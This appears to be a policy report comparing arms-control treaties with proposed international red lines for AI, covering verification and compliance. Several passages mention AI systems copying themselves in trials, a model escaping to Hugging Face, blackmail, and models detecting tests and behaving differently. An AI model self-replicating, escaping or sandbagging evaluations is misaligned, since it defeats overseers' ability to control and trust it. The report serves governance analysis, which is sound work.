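| Agreement | First proposal | Text adopted or agreed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | April 1954 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 9½ years |
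| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 29 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | May 2025, without its annex | Not yet | 6 years so far |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. By METR's 2026 figures, this was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, one of the leading models when governments met at Bletchley, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the month of the New Delhi summit. That is roughly a 200-fold increase in less than three years, during which the summits produced no binding rule.

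The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. Even at the slower rate, it would double about ten times in the six years that states have so far spent on the Pandemic Agreement, an increase of more than 1,000-fold. This calculation is not a forecast. METR mostly uses software tasks, its estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. But if negotiators started work today on a detailed list of dangerous AI systems, the systems on it would probably be obsolete by the time they finished.

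The table also shows that writing the text is often not the slowest part. The test ban took nine years to become politically possible and less than two weeks to draft in its final form. Governments can work out definitions and ways of checking compliance before a treaty becomes politically possible. They can also begin with a short treaty and let its parties update the technical rules, as they did for the ozone layer. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986 and it was in force by January 1989, although states had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and the United States, the largest producer of the chemicals, wanted them controlled.

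Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the important states to agree. A treaty can require that they ratify it before it enters into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. But the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify, and it still isn't in force 30 years later because several of them haven't.

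### Whether states already have a legal duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, states have less need to wait for a treaty. They start from the claim that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, though not on how large it is. They consider the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay, to be a general principle of international law, so it would apply to states without a new treaty. They conclude from this principle and the right to life in human rights law that states must actively regulate AI to reduce the risk.

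The right to life is the stronger half of this argument. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. Extinction would kill a state's own population, so a government couldn't escape this duty by arguing that it owes nothing to foreigners. The events of 2026 also make it harder to call loss of control unforeseeable. But China signed the treaty in 1998 and never ratified it, and the United States ratified it with a declaration that people can't rely on it directly in American courts.

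The precautionary principle has a less secure place in international law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it part of the law that binds all states, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a binding principle. Any risk above zero is also too low a threshold for applying it, because almost any powerful technology would meet that threshold, and so might a decision to give up AI that could have helped to stop a pandemic. A court would need some standard for how probable a danger has to be and how strong the evidence for it has to be.

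Even if the duty exists, it probably requires a serious effort and leaves each government to choose its methods. The United States could reply that it already works with laboratories on testing. Someone would then have to convince a court with power over the United States that this was inadequate. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

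A legal duty may achieve little, as the case of nuclear weapons shows. In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, tried to enforce this duty against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only India, Pakistan and Britain had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

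Climate law offers supporters of the argument a better model. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe each other on climate change, and in July 2025 the court answered that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A majority of the Assembly could ask the same kind of question about AI, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the request. The answer would be advisory, but lawyers could cite it in national courts, whose orders bind governments.

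In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges could name a figure because climate scientists had worked out how much developed countries needed to cut and governments had repeatedly accepted it. No such figure exists for AI, so a judge who agreed that the government had a duty would still have to decide what the government should do.

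## Writing the rule: bans, limits and moratoria

A rule restraining a technology has to be definite, and negotiators have mostly written such rules in one of three ways. They ban the technology for certain purposes, ban listed items or anything above a measurable limit, or halt the technology until certain conditions are met. A ban by purpose covers future inventions, but someone has to judge what people intend. Lists and limits are easier to check but go out of date. A pause can begin before anyone fully understands the danger, though states may never agree on when to end it.

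### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention's first article is one long sentence, and most of its phrases close a loophole.

Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention promises "never in any circumstances" to have biological weapons, so it can't keep a stock for retaliation. Many states had accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an earlier ban on using such weapons, while reserving the right to use them in retaliation.

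Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. It doesn't mention use because the Geneva Protocol already banned that in war, but United Nations records show that the parties have since declared hostile use to be "effectively a violation" of the article. The article also omits research. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg describes a British draft of July 1969 that banned research aimed at production. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left this ban out.

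Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, it doesn't matter where a biological agent or toxin comes from or how someone made it. A state may keep it only if disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose justifies both the kind and the amount. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion, and it names no diseases. It allows a laboratory to keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but the laboratory would struggle to justify keeping a tonne.

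The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention was broad enough to cover synthetic viruses without amendment. Scientists first assembled a virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002, 30 years after the treaty opened for signature. In 2016 the parties confirmed that the treaty covers artificially created or altered agents and all relevant scientific developments, as UNODA's *Science and technology* records.

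*The INTENT Framework* (2025) applies the same reasoning to pathogens designed with AI, since the treaty depends on purpose, not technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues instead that technology is outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum", and proposes extending the convention to cyber-biological threats and damage to infrastructure. Both papers are partly right, because Article I clearly covers a pathogen that an AI model helped to design but doesn't clearly cover the model itself, which is neither a biological agent nor a means of delivering one.

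### When defence looks like offence

People who develop vaccines and people who develop weapons both need to know how a germ infects its victims, evades the immune system and resists drugs. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) compared three secret American projects with the exact words of Article I.

In Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, contractors built small bombs to a Soviet design, filled them with stand-ins for dangerous germs and tested them in a wind tunnel. Some government lawyers thought this was legal because nobody intended to attack anyone. Enemark thinks it was the project most likely to have broken the Biological Weapons Convention. A separate paragraph of Article I bans delivery devices "designed" for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. He points out that a rifle used to stir paint is still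 designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiations, explained that the drafters made this paragraph stricter because a country could otherwise build all the parts of a weapon and call them defensive.

Project Jefferson aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in 1997, in amounts of a gram or less. Enemark thought this was easier to defend, since the paragraph on biological agents allows protective work and the strain was a known threat. But one could argue that a vaccine-resistant strain has no peaceful use in any amount. He was more doubtful about Project Bacchus, which built a small factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory made two pounds of anthrax substitutes, in particles small enough to inhale. His analysis relies on the work of three journalists,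 the only public source on these projects.

Article I was clearest about the bombs, because there it describes an object. Where it depends on purpose, governments tend to trust their own intentions. In 2004 an official at a new American biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". The next year, the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, citing Chinese military research on how bacteria survive in the air.

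In 1970, Leitenberg looked for features that separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that his judgement of any one experiment depended largely on what he knew or suspected about the country's whole programme, which he admitted was circular. Misjudging a country's research can be dangerous. The Soviet Union continued its enormous secret weapons programme partly because it believed that American biodefence was a cover for a weapons programme.

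### Lists and limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines both approaches. As Rhodes and Kemp note, it has a general-purpose criterion like the biological treaty's, but it also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Without the list, inspectors would not know what to look for. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the attack was still illegal because the general-purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical meant as a weapon. States added the Novichoks to the list the following year.

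The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main distinction, between nuclear-weapon states and all others, depends on a date. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, unless the parties amended the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

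The other states accepted this division as part of a bargain. Under Article II they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept inspections. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to pass on weapons or help others to make them. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties to help others with it if they can. Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

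Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as nuclear weapons, so it covers a device whatever its purpose. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and a ban on weapons alone would have let a state build a bomb for digging. India, which had not joined the treaty, called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion.

But the treaty doesn't limit how far a state may enrich uranium under inspection. Most reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. More than half of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at 5%, so a state can get close to a bomb without violating Article II. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed this gap by capping enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms. These limits were clear because inspectors could measure both, but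 the limits lasted only as long as the agreement did.

The bargain is also uneven. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted uranium, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and no number of warheads. The nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm institute's count reported by Geo News. States without the weapons complain about this at every review of the treaty, though other disputes caused the recent failures. In the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the chair of the 2026 review says it failed in important part because of a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, which Article II already forbids. According to diplomats, Iran refused to be singled out in a text that no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, and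 the United States insisted on keeping the sentence.

Two later treaties tried to draw a line that would be the same for everyone.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear explosive devices, for all parties except the five that tested before 1967 | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
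| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Every nuclear explosion | The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, or hosting another state's | All nine nuclear-armed states, every NATO member, Japan, South Korea and Australia |

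The 1996 test ban treaty sets its limit at zero, which avoids arguments about how large a test was. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. It based its estimates of the explosions' size on seismic waves, which travel better through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. Many seismologists concluded that the tests had probably been within the limit. Even a limit of zero leaves some room for dispute, because the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and laboratories run experiments that come close to one. The ban also can't stop a state from building a simple bomb that needs no test, like the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima. It mostly restricts the development of more advanced designs.

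The 2017 treaty has the clearest rule of the three, and 122 states voted for it. Its supporters compare it to the ban on landmines, which they believe changed the behaviour even of some countries that never joined. Opponents reply that it hasn't removed a single warhead, and that disarmament campaigns put more pressure on democracies than on Russia, China or North Korea. The treaty might still make nuclear weapons less acceptable over several decades, but even a clear rule does little to reduce the danger while it binds only states without nuclear weapons.

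### Pausing until conditions are met

Governments have tried to pause geoengineering several times. In October 2010, at Nagoya, Japan, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision against any climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. The decision applies until there is an adequate scientific basis for geoengineering and its risks have been properly considered. It exempts small studies in a controlled setting.

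People often call this decision a moratorium, but it only invites governments to consider the guidance. It doesn't specify how small a small study is or who decides that the science has become adequate. Making the science adequate may require large outdoor experiments on how particles behave in the upper atmosphere, and the decision discourages those experiments. Supporters of the pause accept this because they doubt that the world could ever govern such a technology fairly. Critics worry that in a climate emergency some government would use it anyway, without knowing enough about the side effects.

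A more precise rule exists for the sea. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada, hoping to feed plankton that would absorb carbon and help salmon. The next year, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. It would ban any technique listed in an annex unless a state issued a permit. The only technique listed so far is ocean fertilisation, which states could permit only for genuine research. The parties can add others without rewriting the amendment. The design is sensible, but the amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, and only a handful of more than 50 had done so by 2025.

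Solar geoengineering has no comparable text. In 2019, Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024, it proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering and withdrew that proposal too. African governments and others wanted a commitment not to use the technology, and several feared that even studying it would make it more respectable. If a moratorium depends on scientific findings, someone has to assess the science, and states couldn't agree on who should do that.

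A pause on mirror life should be easier, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no army relies on them. "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in Science in 2024, suggested that governments forbid attempts to create them and that funders refuse to pay for such work. The difficulty is deciding at which stage of research the pause should begin. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that builds proteins, could help chemists make mirror molecules for drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. A ban on only the finished cell would let laboratories publish nearly every step towards it, while a ban on the ribosome would stop useful chemistry that is harmless in itself.

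### Applying the three methods to AI

On 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Governments had not reached such an agreement by the Bridgetown summit in late November 2026. The campaign doesn't endorse particular lines, but its examples restrict either what people use AI for, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons, or what an AI system does or can do, such as copying itself without permission.

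A ban on uses works like the general-purpose criterion, and it has already had some success. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a ban of this kind does not address the risk of losing control of an AI system. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a laboratory may keep anthrax depends on what it intends to do with it. A developer whose AI system escapes may have intended only to make a better product, which a rule about human purposes would not prohibit.

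A limit on training compute can be applied without judging a developer's intent. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Such figures go out of date as developers find more efficient methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could reach the same performance two years later with an eighth of the compute. A treaty could lower the limit on a schedule, but ordinary businesses would then start to cross it.

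The best-known proposal for a pause is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Like the Nagoya decision, the statement does not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so a treaty would have to restrict an earlier stage, such as very large training runs, as one draft treaty already does. Opponents object that a pause would delay medical and scientific benefits and favour any country that ignored it. Supporters think a long delay is a small sacrifice if the alternative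 could be extinction.

Stanciuc reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for red lines in September 2026. He addressed both the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains, which would presumably include countries that make advanced chips. His two examples, escape from a test and blackmail, describe behaviour. An escape is easier to recognise than superintelligence, but observers can detect it only after it has happened. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face would already have crossed Türk's line.

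### Could two inspectors agree on a breach?

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares two possible red lines. A ban on "power-seeking" is hard to apply, because a system may request more computing power just to finish the task it was given. A ban on self-replication looks easier to apply, because self-replication involves identifiable actions. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had already included a red line on self-replication in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

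The *Global Call*'s example would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Honest inspectors could disagree about nearly every part of this wording. Copying a file is easy, so whether a system is "capable" depends on how much access and help it gets. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two freely available models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had given each model access to its own files and the tools to run commands. An inspector who counted a model as capable only if it could first steal its files from a secure data centre might have found no breach.

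Under a treaty with narrower wording, a breach would occur if an AI system started a copy of itself, or of a model made from it, on a computer that the system's operator and the computer's owner had not both approved in writing for that purpose.

| What the AI system does | Under the campaign's example | Under the narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| Installs itself on a stranger's server | Breach | Breach |
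| Starts 50 more copies of itself on machines approved for this | Inspectors may disagree | No breach |
| Rents a server under a general permission to spend money and installs itself there | Inspectors may disagree | Breach |
| Writes most of the code for its successor, which staff then train | Inspectors may disagree | No breach |
| Could copy itself but never has | Inspectors may disagree | No breach |

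Two inspectors looking at the same computer records would usually agree under the narrower wording. Some hard cases remain, such as a new model trained on the old one's answers but not using any of its files. The larger problem, shown in the last two rows, is that the narrower rule allows an AI system to help build a more capable successor and does nothing about a dangerous ability until the system has used it.

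To prevent the first escape, a treaty would need to ban AI systems that are able to copy themselves, and inspectors would need a standard test for that ability. Suppose a system fails if it copies itself even once in 20 attempts, and its true success rate is 5%. Each inspector then has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no successes and passing the system. Two inspectors testing it separately will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. With 100 attempts each, that falls to about 1%. More testing can therefore solve the statistical problem if the attempts are independent, but a model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so both inspectors could wrongly pass it.

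*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a line, as nuclear power plant operators must show that an accident is extremely unlikely. It concedes that the developers of many current language models probably couldn't do this. A government that adopted this standard would halt those models until someone could prove them safe, so a red line against self-replication would in practice become a moratorium on much of the industry.

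## Checking that states comply

Even an unambiguous red line is of no use if breaches go undetected. Verification has to detect any breach large enough to matter, early enough for other states to respond, and without exposing the inspected state's secrets. These aims conflict because the access inspectors need to detect a breach could also let them learn secrets about a reactor, a vaccine or an AI model.

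### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA has expressed the first two aims as numbers. Under its safeguards, states keep accounts of their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. A "significant quantity" is the agency's term for the approximate amount a state would need to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice if that much goes missing.

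| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The detection goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, but only seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal for plutonium metal and still arrive after the state had finished the parts. Some physicists also consider the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. Stricter limits would require more inspections, which states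 would have to pay for and tolerate.

At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, check their serial numbers and measure their radiation. They leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind so that they don't have to be there all year. Plants that handle plutonium as a powder or liquid are much harder to check, because inspectors have to measure the material and every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing has been stolen. With monthly stocktaking, the uncertainty for any one month falls to under 7 kilograms, though the errors can still add up over a year. The IAEA therefore also relies heavily on cameras and seals at such plants.

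Measurements can expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples from its reprocessing plant indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times.

Safeguards are working badly in Iran. In June 2025 the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but in May 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites.

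### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in the country, and they found a weapons programme with thousands of staff and several secret projects to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

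They also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The war stopped the project, but because inspections were six months apart, Iraq could have removed the fuel long before anyone noticed.

Safeguards had failed in Iraq because inspectors came too rarely to protect the declared uranium and had no means of looking for undeclared sites. The second problem was worse, because more frequent visits to declared sites would not have solved it.

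In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol to deal with undeclared sites. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its production of centrifuge parts and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can take swabs to look for the microscopic particles that enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves behind, which are very hard to remove. The state may cover equipment or control where the inspectors walk, provided they can still check what they came to check.

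More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in force, but accepting one is voluntary. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed one by 2025, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. The protocol also does not let inspectors search a whole country. They need a reason to ask about a particular place, and that reason often comes from outside the agency. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz.

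### The Soviet programme under the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. If it did, they would have no threshold quantity to look for, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it in 1972. Within about two years it had founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

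In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory but couldn't prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, American and Russian scientists showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

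Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the decisive evidence about the wider programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the organisation did. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw far more production capacity than vaccines would need and a chamber that looked suitable for testing germs with explosives. Their hosts denied that any of it was for weapons. The visitors left convinced that it was, but without proof that would have settled an argument at the UN. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but these ended within a few years, before any foreigner had seen its main military laboratories.

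### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 states began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. A working text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send an initial declaration to a new organisation, possibly within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. By spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under this draft, states would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, and could investigate a specific accusation with the approval of the new organisation's council.

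The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001 and said that redrafting would not fix it. His government thought the protocol wouldn't catch or deter a state determined to cheat, because almost any biological facility has peaceful uses. It also thought inspections would endanger American biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and it worried that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on dangerous materials.

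CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that the consensus rule then halted the talks, although some delegations wanted to continue without the United States.

The objection about secrets was at least sincere. Project Clear Vision, the secret American work on germ bombs, had ended the year before. Someone who believed the project was defensive would consider it a legitimate secret, though a critic would call it the best argument for inspections. Supporters of the draft, including most of America's European allies, accepted that it couldn't prove compliance but expected it to make cheating harder and give states some way to follow up on suspicions.

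### Can biology be inspected?

Sceptics argue that inspectors would have to judge a state's intentions, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine one month and a biological weapon the next, and staff can clean it in between. Finding anthrax in a laboratory would also prove little about intent. A report that found no violations could even do harm by giving other governments false confidence.

Supporters reply that a programme large enough to arm a military needs production plants, test sites, munitions and many people who know what they are for. They can also cite Iraq, which denied having any biological weapons programme. UN inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and they couldn't account for some 17 tonnes of it. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had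 run an offensive programme, and the following month that it had filled weapons. However, the inspectors needed four years to get this far, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

Both sides can be right because they are considering different kinds of breach. Evidence from Iraq and the Soviet Union suggests that inspectors with good access can usually recognise a large military programme. But a state wouldn't need a large programme to make a weapon from a contagious pathogen, since the pathogen would multiply in its victims. Inspections would therefore give the least assurance about the kind of biological weapon most likely to threaten humanity as a whole.

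### The working group in December 2026

States returned to the question of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 2022, when they set up a working group. The group's mandate, quoted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), is to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects".

By early December 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention working group had no agreed report, and its mandate was about to run out. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the final meeting for 7 to 11 December. When the previous session ended in August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5% of the text. But states can abandon the parts they have agreed to if they don't agree on the whole, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chair had also set aside the hardest disputes,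 including whether the new bodies would have to decide everything by consensus.

| Issue | What divides the states |
|---|---|
| Verification | The United States has concerns about wording on legally binding measures |
| How the new bodies decide | Russia wants the consensus rule written into the text; Germany and others have not accepted this |
| Links between topics | Iran won't settle some paragraphs until it sees the final text on help for poorer states |
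| Trade in biological materials | Some importing states want to challenge refused exports; exporting states want to keep the final say |
| Money from outside the treaty | The United States objected to donors that are not states parties, such as the EU; all the others who spoke were in favour |

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections at recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly support the draft. In December 2025 Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. At the same session, the CBW Events observer couldn't tell whether one unnamed delegation was trying to perfect the text or to use up the time. Russia's objections to the role of observers have also prevented the parties from holding a substantive annual meeting since 2022.

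The American position has changed less since 2001 than one might expect. In August the US delegate asked to keep a paragraph on verification open. One of her government's concerns, according to a United Nations transcript, was "the legally binding aspect of it". Even so, by the end of that week delegates had agreed on almost all of the list of subjects that future verification talks might cover.

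*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the issue of trade as still deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript.

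The draft would set up a body to review science, another to organise help for poorer states, and an open-ended group to continue discussing compliance and verification. Even if states agreed on the draft, it would not provide for inspections, and the parties would have to approve it at their review conference in 2027.

Until then, a state that suspects a breach has few options. It can complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, which only Russia and China supported. The UN had said that March that it had no information about any breach, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. The Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack but not a suspected laboratory. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states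 asked him to review the 1990 rules for such investigations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). An update could be useful, but it could also let states weaken the one mechanism that doesn't need the Security Council's approval.

### Why AI proposals count chips

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them, so inspectors can't be sure they have seen every copy. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so other states can detect them. Governments can deny access to advanced chips. The number of operations used in training is a measurable, if rough, guide to what a model can do.

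Advanced chips are also easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the special memory these chips need. A treaty organisation could track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

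Counting chips is not enough if developers keep finding ways to do more with each one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took no more computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight. He argues that a lasting halt to the development of superintelligence would have to restrict research as well as chips. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt.

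### Twenty-eight ways to verify limits on research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that states comply with such restrictions, but does not decide which research a treaty should forbid. A few, such as better security for existing models, prevent breaches instead of detecting them.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Gap that Scher acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | AI research leaves a smaller physical trace than earlier weapons programmes |
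| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance review of research plans | Inspectors must know that the review covers the right code and that the reviewing AI is reliable |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Covers only the chips that inspectors know about |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Protection of models, algorithms and data | Company security probably can't keep out a well-resourced state |

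Many of these methods have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less reassuring precedent. Its parties can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever requested one.

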